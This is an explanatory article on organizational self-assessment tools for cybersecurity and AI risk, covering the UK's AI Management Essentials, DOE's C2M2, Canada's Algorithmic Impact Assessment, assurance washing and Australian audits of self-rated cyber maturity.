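# Self-assessment tools and false confidence: how risk questionnaires, maturity models and dashboards mislead, and how AI risk tools can state their limits

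## What self-assessment tools are, and how they differ from audits and certificates

A self-assessment is an organization's own judgment of its practices or systems, usually made with a set form. Organizations use self-assessments to examine their cybersecurity, handling of personal data, environmental and social record and, more recently, use of artificial intelligence. Most of the forms cover controls, which are measures that reduce a risk, such as two-step login or testing a system before release. An audit, in the everyday sense, is a judgment made by someone outside the organization, and a certificate is a formal statement that an outside judgment was favorable. The results can look much alike on paper, and a reader who mistakes a self-assessment for a certificate ends up with false confidence, meaning a stronger belief that a risk is under control than the evidence supports.

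### Four kinds of tool

The simplest self-assessment tool is the questionnaire. A typical example is *AI Management Essentials* (2024), a consultation draft from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The department wrote it mainly for small firms and start-ups, and drew the questions from two existing frameworks for managing AI risk and from the EU's AI Act. A respondent ticks yes or no for whether the organization keeps a record of its AI systems, then marks whether the record covers all, most or some of them, and later how often anyone updates it. The questions cover the organization's processes, not its AI products, so a firm could tick every box in good faith and still run a hiring tool that discriminates.

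A maturity model is a scale of levels, from improvised to well established, on which an organization places its practices. The US Department of Energy (DOE) developed its *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* with power and fuel companies in mind. It contains more than 350 security practices in ten domains, including risk management and incident response. The levels run from 0 to 3. According to Industrial Cyber's *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model*, an organization reaches level 2 in a domain only if it performs all the practices of levels 1 and 2 there, and it can be at level 3 in one domain and level 1 in another. DOE's *C2M2 Self Evaluation Guide* describes a one-day session, sponsored by a senior manager, in which staff who know the practices meet with a facilitator and agree on an answer for each one.

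An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before a system is in use, of whom the system could harm and how the organization will prevent that harm. Canada's federal government requires one for automated decisions. According to Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), an agency fills in a scored questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live. The score sets an impact level, which determines extra duties such as peer review, human intervention or staff training. The agency's own answers therefore determine how much extra work it must do, which gives it an incentive to understate the system's impact.

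The last kind, the dashboard, reduces many answers or measurements to a few scores, colours or charts. It often summarizes the results of one of the other tools. The energy department's free software turns a finished C2M2 workshop into a graphical report that summarizes the answers by level and domain. DSIT similarly planned to rate each section of its questionnaire to give users a concise view of their "AI management system health", although the ratings would be based on ticked boxes about procedures.

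### Who assesses, and what each can vouch for

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for the field, sorts assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment comes from the organization that provides the thing being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. An assessment by a consultant is still first-party if the organization controls the consultant. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser, a consumer group or a regulator acting to protect consumers. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

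Writers on AI use "second party" and "third party" in different ways. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, follows the common AI usage, in which the "second party" is a reviewer under contract to the company it reviews. Goodman and Trehu do the same. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes colleagues elsewhere in the company. So "a third party assessed this system" could refer to an independent testing body or to the company's own risk department. It is safer to ask who did the assessment and on what terms.

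An organization knows its own systems best. Its staff see them before launch, know the plans and can talk candidly to one another, so it can describe in detail what it does. But it cannot give outsiders a reason to believe that description. Bogen notes that companies free to design their own tests may pick the methods most likely to make them look good, or report only the good results. Bogen concludes that such efforts alone are unlikely to produce lasting confidence that a company meets anyone else's expectations.

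A customer assessing a supplier has a better incentive, because it suffers if the product is faulty. But it can vouch for little beyond whether the supplier meets the customer's needs, and its assessment depends on what the supplier lets it see. Firms that buy AI services often know little about the vendor's internal processes or training data, according to respondents to the UK government's consultation on its questionnaire.

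An outside reviewer can vouch for the most, but how far a reader can trust the review depends heavily on its terms. A reviewer with a contract gets documents and interviews, but may also hope for another contract. Journalists and academics with no contract can publish what they like, but they usually see only the public version of a system after release, when the harm may already have happened. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue hired the firm ORCAA, then put the report behind a legal agreement, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Pymetrics worked with academic researchers who published their contract, protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a grant before any results existed, and pymetrics had no right to edit the findings. A reader has much better grounds for trusting the second audit, although both were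 done by outsiders under contract and stuck to a narrow set of claims. Other scholars criticized the second audit too for apparent conflicts of interest.

### Assurance, independent check, certification

Assurance means grounds for confidence in a claim, given to someone who cannot check it alone. A UK government roadmap uses company accounts as an example. An investor cannot inspect the books, so an independent accountancy firm does, and the investor can then rely on the figures. The *Glossary of Terms* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines assurance as "justified confidence" that an AI system works in context in a trustworthy way and as claimed. The word "justified" matters because any well-designed form can produce confidence, even when there are no good grounds for it.

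In an independent check, someone outside the assessed organization examines its answers or its system. A company can correctly use the word "audit" for a check it did alone. ISO defines an audit as a process of gathering information and judging it objectively against requirements set beforehand, and NTIA explicitly says that organizations can audit their own systems.

Certification is narrower and means a formal statement by an independent body that stated requirements are met. *Certification*, from the European data project Gaia-X, reproduces the ISO definition, "third-party attestation". Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are fulfilled. When an organization makes the statement about itself, the correct term is a declaration. Electropedia's *first-party attestation* (2018) rules out the term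 "self-certification", on the ground that readers would confuse it with the work of certification bodies.

That advice has had limited success. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, keeps a public register where AI providers can list a completed questionnaire, currently Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Providers can also submit their answers to an automated check, which returns a score and adds a badge to the listing, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists the outcome as a "Level 1 certification", although no outside auditor takes part and ISO would call it a declaration. Buyers also encourage use of the stronger word. Local Government Association's *DSIT Consultation*, from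 the body representing English councils, suggested exploring a certification for vendors that merely complete the UK questionnaire.

Even a genuine certificate gives assurance only about the stated requirements, and it is not in itself a legal guarantee. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution, speaking in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice*, distinguishes testing, which covers products, from certification, which covers the organization. His institution certifies organizations against ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such a certificate is evidence that a company runs the required kind of management system, but weak evidence about whether any one of its chatbots gives safe medical advice.

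### Assurance washing and its relatives

Assurance washing is presenting a weak or unchecked assessment as if it gave strong grounds for confidence. The term has no settled definition and works by analogy with older ones. The first of these, greenwashing, means signalling a commitment to the environment without sufficiently having one or acting on it. Ethics washing applies the same idea to ethics. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) found that the definitions they reviewed commonly describe an organization whose behaviour or intentions do not match what it signals about ethics. An organization that behaves badly but signals nothing about ethics is therefore not ethics washing.

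Goodman and Trehu applied the idea to audits. They argue that an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company complies with norms and laws, so the company claims credit without doing the work. They think a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst an excuse for the harm it was supposed to reduce. This commonly happens, they say, when a firm audits itself without clear standards. Outside involvement alone does not solve the problem, and they cite a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance at Google while courts were ruling against the company. Their abstract attributes part of the problem to readers' expectations, calling it "fanciful at this stage" to expect algorithmic audits to work like established financial ones. Mozilla, in a comment in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, puts more weight on incentives, arguing that without independence and access, nobody can be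 sure that a company did not commission its audit for "audit-washing". Assurance washing is a broader term that also covers questionnaires, maturity levels and dashboards that no auditor has seen.

Biddle and colleagues found that some accounts of washing require an intent to mislead, some rest on behaviour, and some mix the two. They chose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. That seems right for someone deciding whether to believe a published result, since a claim is equally unfounded whether its author was lying or mistaken.

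The right response to false confidence depends on intent, though, and much false confidence is honest. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool*, the government's response to 65 comments on the draft questionnaire, reports that technical terms and subjective questions could make it hard for organizations without expertise to answer accurately. A small firm that says yes to a question about bias because its vendor said so is not lying. Threatening it with a fine would probably make it stop filling in forms. It needs clearer questions, a request for evidence beside each answer, and a limit statement, which is the part of a tool or report that says what the result does not show. DSIT's draft included a statement that the tool gives no formal certification and that completing it does not represent compliance with the frameworks behind it.

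None of this would deter a company that knows its answers are false, because it will leave the limit statement off the sales slide. The useful remedies for deliberate misrepresentation are outside inspection of the evidence, protection for staff who speak up, and penalties. A good deal of behaviour falls between honest error and deliberate misrepresentation, such as choosing the test one expects to pass and half believing the result. Bogen recommends that evaluators define an acceptable result before they run the test, which helps here because it removes a temptation without accusing anybody.

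### The case for self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment have a better case than the talk of washing suggests, partly because it is inexpensive. The C2M2 model and its software are free, US energy companies can get a free facilitator, and the assessment takes about a day.

Audits also reach fewer businesses than self-assessments can. Goodman and Trehu reported in 2022 that Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, put the number of reputable algorithm-auditing firms at only 10 to 20. The supply has grown since, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Most small businesses that use AI will never be audited, so without a self-assessment they would realistically have no assessment at all.

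People also learn from filling in a self-assessment. Respondents to the UK consultation said the questionnaire encouraged reflection and exposed gaps, and they liked its focus on basics that organizations often overlook. In a C2M2 workshop, a network engineer and a manager have to discuss and agree on whether the company does what its policy says. An outside reviewer can later use the record of their answers as a starting point.

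In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the software trade group BSA warns that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make them less thorough and bring fewer problems to light. BSA's members have an obvious interest in not publishing, but the reasoning holds up because people admit more when no penalty follows. DOE apparently agrees, since it never collects the results of the self-evaluations it helps with, and its tools keep the data on the user's own device. But if answers are frank because no outsider will read them, outsiders have less reason to trust a score that an organization chooses to publish.

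NTIA accepted most of this but still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because organizations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. There is some data from cybersecurity on how much more forgiving they might be. Goodman and Trehu allow an exception where the standard is already clear. They write that self-audit might be enough under a proposed Washington, DC law against algorithmic discrimination, because civil rights law has long defined discrimination and companies would have to report their findings to the attorney general.

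### Three readers of one result

A finished self-assessment has up to three groups of readers. The team that filled it in knows which answers were generous or rushed. The team's managers see the chart and use it to decide where money and attention go. Outsiders (customers, regulators, investors and the people the system affects) may see only a grade or a badge.

The UK questionnaire shows how much changes when a government buyer, rather than the firm that completed a self-assessment, uses the result. Nearly everyone who responded liked the questionnaire as a learning aid. When DSIT raised the possibility of requiring suppliers to complete it before selling AI to the government, respondents mostly liked the incentive but pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers. In February 2026 the department announced that it would neither publish the tool nor require it in procurement, and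 would write simpler guidance for small firms instead.

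## Choosing the purpose and writing the questions

An organization may fill in a self-assessment to learn about its own practices, to win a customer, or to satisfy a regulator. Questions that suit one purpose often suit the others badly. Questions for learning can be broad, because staff will talk them through, and "we don't know" is one of the most useful answers. A buyer needs questions about the product that let it compare suppliers, and it needs evidence for their answers, because every supplier wants the contract. A regulator needs terms that match the law, a named person who is responsible for the answers, and a duty to keep them up to date.

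Canada's mandatory questionnaire for automated government decisions is a regulatory tool. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must publish the final results and be ready to supply documents that support their answers. Near the top of the form, the respondent names the senior official in charge of the program. These features would make little sense on a form meant to help a start-up find its own weak spots.

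### When a learning tool becomes a buying tool

The UK's AI Management Essentials illustrates the problem with using one form for two purposes. DSIT developed it as a learning aid, through three pilots with industry and three workshops, before consulting on its use in procurement. Penketh (2025), in *BCS’ Response*, collected the views of six specialists for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. One of them, Alan Brown, a professor of digital economy, said the tool's real value was in "the thinking that takes place underneath the simple yes or no answers". A buyer would receive only the answers, and Brown warned that vendors might respond superficially unless procurement staff had the expertise to interpret them.

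English councils would have been among those buyers. The Local Government Association objected that yes/no answers without supporting evidence made it hard to evaluate vendors, in a market it called "rife with inflated claims". It asked for graded answers, space for explanations and a way to upload documents. It also said that councils differ widely in their capacity to assess such material, so it wanted outside verification as well for high-risk uses.

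Procurement also changes how people answer. Steve Sands, another of the BCS specialists, suggested adding "in progress" to some of the yes/no questions. This is a clear improvement on a form used for learning, since it tells a manager what to finish, but it lets a supplier bidding for a contract claim credit for work that may never be done. A frank supplier that ticks "no" may also lose to a rival that ticks "yes" with little evidence, and will be tempted to tick "yes" itself next time.

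The main reason DSIT gave for abandoning the tool in February 2026 was that its scope was too broad, not the procurement problem. It concluded that a single form could not easily meet the different needs of organizations of every size and role. A firm that uses a chatbot had to answer much the same questions as a firm that trains its own models. Respondents had asked for separate routes through the form and more on monitoring systems after launch. Because the department dropped the tool, the UK never learned how the questionnaire would have worked in procurement, although buyers' objections seem strong enough to have required a different form.

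### Policy, practice and result

Suppose a form asks a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, "Do you test for bias?" The firm can truthfully say yes if one engineer once compared the scores of men and women on an early version. The question doesn't specify which system, which groups, how recently or what counts as a test, so different readers will interpret it differently. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025) notes that a software engineer may approach a question about reducing bias differently from a policymaker. The engineer may think of a script that runs before each release, and the policymaker of an approved procedure.

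One way to make the question more definite is to ask, "Do you have a policy on testing for bias?" This is easy to answer, and a buyer can ask to see the policy. But a truthful "yes" now means less, because a firm can have a policy without ever having run a test. The gap between policy and practice can be very wide. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on large companies in 2022, in which 76% reported ethics commitments, ethics staff or public advocacy on ethics, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Some companies may do such work without reporting it, but that would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

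Asking about policies can also make an organization look worse than it is. A start-up told Dotan and colleagues that it had working ethics processes but feared that its lack of written policies would overshadow them. Small firms often act first and write the policy later, so a form that starts with policies favors a company with a large legal department over one with careful engineers.

Comparisons between countries have had the same problem. The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI mainly assessed whether a country had a governance framework and how enforceable that type of framework was. The second edition, described in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), adds questions about whom the framework covers and whether it provides for an implementing body, a budget and monitoring. These are better questions, but a budget in a framework shows only that the country plans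 to spend the money.

The next version of the question is about practice: "Do you regularly test for bias and record the results?" Dotan and colleagues use a similar statement, "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to this AI system". Their maturity model turns the recommendations of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into 60 such statements under nine topics. They avoid statements like "Our AI systems are fair" because an evaluator can verify actions much more easily than qualities such as fairness. They also sort the statements by stage of development, so that nobody has to answer questions about monitoring a system that hasn't been built.

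A "yes" now means that somebody does the work, but not that the product is any good. The firm could test its ranking software every three months, record each time it ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and change nothing.

The UK draft did not fill this gap. DSIT asked whether a firm had defined fairness, whether it had ways to detect unfair outcomes under its own definitions, whether it monitored fairness over time, and how often it reviewed these processes. Another section covered action against bias in training data. DSIT did not ask in either section what any test had found. Some respondents doubted even the questions about how often firms reviewed their AI policies and records, since the quality of a review matters more than its date. The routing was also odd, because a firm with no definition of fairness for any of its systems skipped the rest of the fairness section, including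 the question about detecting unfair outcomes. DSIT left the scoring for a final version that never appeared, so it is unclear whether the skipped questions would have counted against the firm.

To learn whether the testing does any good, the form has to include the question "What did the last test find, and what did you do about it?" Canada's questionnaire comes close to this, as worded in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Before launch, a department states whether it has assessed how the system performs for people who differ in gender, age, race, language, disability and so on. If it has, it must state whether it found differences, whether they are justified, and whether it has considered and addressed their further effects. It must also describe the differences and anything it did to reduce them. If it has not, it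 must explain why.

A department that found a serious disparity therefore cannot omit it without giving a false or evasive answer. The one weak point is that the department itself decides whether a difference in performance is justified, and answers yes or no. It has to describe the difference, but no follow-up question explicitly covers the justification, which an outside reader would most want to see.

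Dotan and colleagues chose not to score results. They point out that NIST made the same choice, and argue that fairness depends so much on context that organizations should be able to decide how to define and measure it. They admit that this leaves room for ethics washing, because an organization can appear mature under their model while its systems do harm. They reply that companies can also manipulate direct measures of harm, and that a voluntary framework puts less pressure on companies to manipulate anything.

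The first reply is true but incomplete. If a company publishes false error rates for men and women, someone with access to the system can test and refute them, but a statement that the company regularly evaluates fairness gives them much less to refute. The second reply holds only as long as nothing depends on the score. A buyer who required a score of 4 from every supplier would bring back the pressure, and the councils' interest in the UK tool suggests this could easily happen.

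Questions about results also have drawbacks. A firm may have no data on applicants' race or disability, so it cannot honestly report whether results differ between groups. A good result also applies only to the version tested, while a sound process makes the firm more likely to catch the next problem. Ideally, a form should ask about both. If there is room for only one, a buyer should probably ask about results, and a firm that wants to improve should start with its process.

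### One system or the whole organization

"Do you test for bias?" is also ambiguous when a firm has many systems. DSIT offered three answers to most of its fairness questions: yes for all systems, yes for some, and not for any. A firm that tests nine minor systems but not its tenth, which ranks job applicants, would tick "some". A second firm that tests only its applicant-ranking system would also tick "some", although only the second has tested its riskiest system.

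Canada largely avoids this by requiring a separate questionnaire for each system. This also suits a council as a buyer, because it needs to know about the particular product it is buying. But questionnaires about single systems cannot answer questions about the whole organization, such as whether anyone keeps a complete list of the systems or has the authority to switch one off.

A form about one product can also go out of date without anyone noticing. The Local Government Association observed that existing suppliers increasingly add AI to software that councils already use, often without a new procurement. A council that asked about bias when it bought the software would have no answers about a feature added two years later. It needs to ask how the supplier, as an organization, assesses new features and tells customers about them.

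With the model from Dotan and colleagues, an evaluator can score each system and combine the results, or judge the organization as a whole. Judging the whole organization is quicker, and many practitioners told the researchers they wanted a less detailed evaluation. But it can hide differences like the one between the two firms with ten systems.

The tense of a question also affects what its answer means. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire twice, so many of the questions come in two versions. At the design stage, for example, a department states whether it *will* assess performance for different groups, and before launch it states whether it *has* done so. A "yes" at the design stage is a promise, and a reader who overlooks the project phase at the top of the form could mistake it for a finding. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the second round partly to confirm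 that the answers match the system the department built. Departments must also review their answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change.

### Ticks, grades and evidence

Yes/no answers are quick to give and easy to compare, but a firm with a thorough testing program and a firm that tested for a single afternoon can both answer "yes". A graded scale can separate them if it defines its grades, rather than using an undefined word like "sometimes". DSIT added a note to its question about whether a firm responds to concerns "in a timely manner", saying that timeliness is subjective and suggesting 72 hours as a rule of thumb. The note makes the answer much more informative and adds only one line to the form.

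Dotan and colleagues define their grades with three criteria. *Coverage* is the share of the recommended activities under a topic that the organization carries out, so a company that tests for security problems but not for bias gets less credit than one that tests for both. *Robustness* is how well the organization carries them out. It rates higher if it does them regularly, under company-wide policies, with trained staff and enough resources, adjusts them when circumstances change, and involves senior management and the main business units. *Input diversity* is the range of people inside and outside the company whose views inform the work. The evaluator rates each criterion low, medium or high, and the three ratings give a score from 1 (all low) to 5 (all high). If an untrained employee tests the applicant-ranking software once and consults nobody, the firm can truthfully answer yes to "Do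 you test for bias?", but it will score low on robustness and input diversity.

The evaluator must also give evidence and reasons for each score. The evidence can be a company document or first-hand knowledge of how the work is done. The researchers ask evaluators to distinguish finding no evidence of a practice from finding evidence that it does not happen. A yes/no form would probably record both as "no".

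Dotan and colleagues' worked example shows why the reasons for a score matter more than the number. They scored OpenAI and Duolingo, the language-learning company, on how well each measures its risks, using one public document from 2023 for each. OpenAI's was a 1,200-word statement of its approach to safety, which they rated low on all three criteria, for a score of 1. Duolingo's was an 18-page set of standards for its English test, which they rated high on coverage, medium on robustness and low on input diversity, for a score of 3. The evidence shows only that Duolingo had published a more detailed account, but someone who saw just the two numbers might conclude that it measured its risks better. They say that each score is based on the one document, and that OpenAI published a much more detailed 27-page framework later that year, though it dealt only with catastrophic risks.

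They expect "vast variations" in how evaluators apply the criteria, and regard some subjectivity as a strength because the aim is to explain a judgment, not to produce an objective score. That is reasonable for a company trying to improve, but it is a serious defect for a buyer comparing two bids, since the difference between a 3 and a 4 may come entirely from who did the scoring.

Canada's questionnaire requires an explanation for many of its tick-box answers. When it asks whether the training data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, a department can answer yes, no or unsure, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires an explanation for each. A department that answers "no" has to describe how it confirmed their absence, so it cannot easily say "no" just because nobody looked. Under the general instructions, however, a respondent who does not know an answer should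 choose the option with the lowest score, which on a question about risk is the one that makes the system look safest.

Respondents can also fill a text box without saying much. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning model used in employment insurance include an answer about how the department would keep the system to its stated purpose. The answer begins by stressing the importance of following the Treasury Board's rules and approval process, which every department has to do anyway. It then says staff will do random manual checks on claims where the model predicts no change in benefits. The second part is far more useful to a reader because an auditor could ask for the records of those checks.

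A document attached to an answer helps only if somebody compares the two. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), researchers sent questions to staff in different business units and then interviewed them. They also checked what staff had told them against workflows, project files and internal policies, and looked for gaps. This takes far longer than ticking boxes. A small firm could not do it for 60 statements, but it could for the five or six answers that matter most to the people its systems affect.

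A buyer's question to the applicant-ranking firm might become: "For the version now on sale, when did you last compare results across groups? Which groups and which measure did you use, what differences did you find, what did you change, and where is the report?" The firm would have to give details instead of ticking a box, and the buyer could check most of them. A team that only wants to learn would find this a demanding first question. "Do we test for bias, and what might our tests miss?" would probably start a better conversation.

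### Whether the test itself is sound

A detailed and truthful answer can still rest on a poor test, and official guidance sometimes helps spread poor tests. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed more than 30 AI governance tools and related items from governments and international bodies. Of the 18 they examined in detail, seven (39%) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that researchers have criticized as unsuitable for judging AI systems.

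One of the three is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring. Under the rule, selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group counts as evidence of discrimination. If the ranking software puts forward 50% of men, it fails if it puts forward 38% of women (a ratio of 76%) but passes if it puts forward 41% (a ratio of 82%). US officials treat the rule as a first check and warn that smaller differences can also be discriminatory, but software developers built the 80% threshold into fairness tools that people now use outside hiring and outside the United States. The other two, SHAP and LIME, are related techniques for explaining why a system produced a particular output. Computer scientists have criticized both.

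So the applicant-ranking firm could run a well-known fairness tool, pass at 82%, report the result honestly and still be treating women unfairly. It could also pass when women and Black applicants are checked separately, yet treat Black women unfairly, which researchers call fairness gerrymandering. A question about which groups the firm compared would reveal this only if it covered combinations of groups.

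The 39% includes tools that merely mention a disputed method, and Kaye and Dixon give no separate figure for tools that recommend one. Chile's standard bidding terms mention LIME as something a supplier could use. Singapore's financial regulator also presented SHAP and LIME as options in one document, but cautioned that such techniques may themselves introduce bias. By contrast, Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, built SHAP into its software. Only one of the 18 tools appears to name the four-fifths rule directly, while several refer to fairness software that contains it. The 39% therefore shows how far disputed methods had spread into official guidance by 2023, but the share of tools that recommended them must be somewhat lower.

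Leaving technical methods out of a form does not solve the problem. Dubai's government offers a self-assessment in which respondents answer yes or no to statements, for example that their organization has taken steps to treat people in the same circumstances equally. The tool then produces scores for fairness, accountability and transparency, which nobody audits. Chile's guidance for public bodies that buy AI is more promising. It makes the buyer, not the vendor, responsible for determining the fairness measures, though the two are meant to work together on the choice. This gives the vendor less opportunity to pick the measure that makes its product look best.

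Since that review, the questionnaires have changed more than the evidence about them has. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it. By May 2026 it had 65 and 41. The officials who maintain the tool have repeatedly revised its criteria and scoring, and call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Researchers have also begun to study how organizations use such tools. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) examines their use in Canada, Chile and Singapore.

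The tools themselves have had little testing. In comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, the World Privacy Forum was still asking for support to build a repeatable way of testing them. Dotan and colleagues tested their model on a convenience sample of start-up leaders, investors and ethics experts, and left wider trials for later. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* reports a study with simulated users and leaves trials in real industries to future work.

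## Answering the questions: how self-scores compare with independent findings in cybersecurity

Even an honest person can give a wrong answer to a well-written question. Cybersecurity has some of the best evidence on how often this happens, because several governments have collected organizations' ratings of their own defenses for years and sent outsiders to check some of them. The outsiders mostly found that the ratings were too high or lacked enough evidence. Australian auditors also found agencies that had rated themselves too low.

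### Why honest answers go wrong

Someone filling in a form that asks whether all administrators use two-step login may not know the answer, especially if another company runs part of the network. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* for 2020–21 says that one large Australian agency's rating fell sharply within a year because controls managed by another party were poorly monitored. In other organizations there is hardly anyone to ask. The UK National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes several departments in which more than half of the cyber security posts were vacant in 2023–24, which kept core assurance work from running effectively.

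A respondent who knows the facts still has to decide what the question's words mean. Before November 2023, the Australian government's standard did not specify what could count as a step in two-step login, and some agencies relied on weak methods such as security questions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which writes the standard, then tightened it. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of government bodies reaching Maturity Level 2 on this measure, the level required of departments, fell from 54% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and had recovered only to 34% by 2025. ASD attributes the drop to the new requirements, not to weaker defenses. The earlier answers could have been sincere, but a reader who took "two-step login" to mean something a fraudster could not easily get around would have trusted them too much.

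Respondents may also describe what they plan to do instead of what they do now. A manager who has approved two-step login for every administrator, signed the contract and set a date can easily consider the job done. In 2025, 91% of Australian government bodies told ASD that they had planned work to improve their cyber security, but only 83% of those bodies had funded it.

Respondents may also be rewarded for a high score with a contract, a good performance review or less scrutiny from the minister. They can inflate their scores without lying. If nine out of ten administrators use two-step login, a respondent who needs a high score will be tempted to treat the tenth as an exception and answer yes. A security team that wants a bigger budget, however, has a reason to report problems.

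### What psychology adds

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), by Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan, combines 22 meta-analyses, each a summary of many studies. The studies compared people's ratings of their own abilities, in areas such as languages, sport and medicine, with measures such as test scores and supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore account for only about 8% of the differences in performance (0.29 squared).

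Results varied widely around the average, from 0.09 in one meta-analysis to 0.63 in another. People judged themselves more accurately when they rated a specific skill instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored.

A low correlation does not mean that people overrate themselves, because correlation does not measure overrating. If everyone added exactly ten points to their true score, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of overrating among tournament chess players, published in *Psychological Science* by Patrick Heck, Daniel Benjamin, Daniel Simons and a colleague. These players have precise public ratings based on their results, yet they tended to think they were better than their ratings indicated. The researchers concluded that hard facts do little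 to reduce unwarranted optimism about oneself.

These findings transfer only partly to organizations. A person asked "How good a driver are you?" must rely on an impression, but a company asked whether its administrators use two-step login can check the settings. Several people can also answer together and correct one another, as in the workshops the US Department of Energy designed for its maturity model.

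On the other hand, organizations can go wrong in ways a single person cannot. An engineer may know about a gap that the manager who signs the form never hears of, or the manager may hear about it and leave it out. So 0.29 is not an estimate of how accurate company questionnaires are. The finding about specific skills probably applies to companies too, because the answer to a narrow question about a setting depends less on impressions than the answer to "How mature is your security?"

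### The Australian audits

Australia has unusually good public evidence on how accurately organizations score themselves, because its government departments and agencies must rate their own cyber security every year and the national auditor has repeatedly examined the ratings. The rules are based on eight technical measures called the Essential Eight, which include installing security updates promptly, limiting administrator rights and keeping backups. Four of the eight were mandatory at the time of these audits. Agencies rated themselves as Ad hoc, Developing, Managing or Embedded, and the government required at least Managing.

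In 2020–21 the Australian National Audit Office reviewed the previous year's self-ratings at 18 large agencies. Its staff read policies and procedures, interviewed people, looked at the results of earlier technical assessments and tested some of the measures on the agencies' finance and personnel systems. Five agencies had rated themselves at the Managing level, but only one of them had appropriate evidence for its rating.

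Some of the four agencies could not produce evidence for their ratings, while the auditors' own tests contradicted the ratings of others. The auditors did not say how many fell into each group, so the audit does not quite support the claim that four out of five agencies overstated their security. An agency that cannot produce evidence may still have the control. For example, it could have removed unnecessary administrator rights last spring and kept no record. Such an agency has broken the government's rules, which require evidence, and an outsider has no good reason to believe its rating, but its systems may be as safe as it said.

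The self-ratings and the audits also differed in scope. Most agencies had rated their computing environment as a whole because they assumed that finance and personnel systems faced the same risks as everything else. The auditors were mainly interested in those systems because they were checking financial statements. An agency's rating could therefore have been accurate for most of its network but not for the part the auditors tested.

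Some agencies had made the opposite mistake, reporting that they did not meet the requirements when the auditors considered that they did. The agencies blamed differing interpretations of the scope and intent of the rules. So optimism cannot explain all the errors in Australia, and clearer wording would have helped agencies that rated themselves too low as well as those that rated themselves too high.

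Results improved in the next round. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2022) found that two of the 19 agencies reviewed had rated themselves at Managing, and both had evidence to support the rating. Agencies may have become more careful once they knew they would be asked for evidence, but the numbers are too small to tell. The report also states that the number of agencies reporting this level had not changed since the previous round, which seems inconsistent with the earlier figure of five.

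Another audit, from March 2021, looked at fewer agencies in more depth. Three of them had reported that at least one of the four mandatory measures was fully in place, and the Australian National Audit Office found that two of the three were wrong about one measure each. One of the two was the Attorney-General's Department, which wrote the guidance and ran the self-assessment system for the whole government. It had wrongly reported that it fully met the requirement for updating operating systems. Smaller agencies probably also found it hard to judge their own compliance.

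The trouble arose partly because agencies had to work with two maturity scales. ASD's had three levels and the Attorney-General's Department's had four, and the auditors wanted clearer guidance on how they corresponded. Nobody in government checked whether the ratings were accurate. When the auditors recommended that the Attorney-General's Department obtain some assurance about this, it agreed only "in principle". A separate Australian National Audit Office audit, *Administration of the Revised Protective Security Policy Framework*, found that the department had not addressed the risk of optimism bias and that its advice to government was limited because it relied on what agencies reported.

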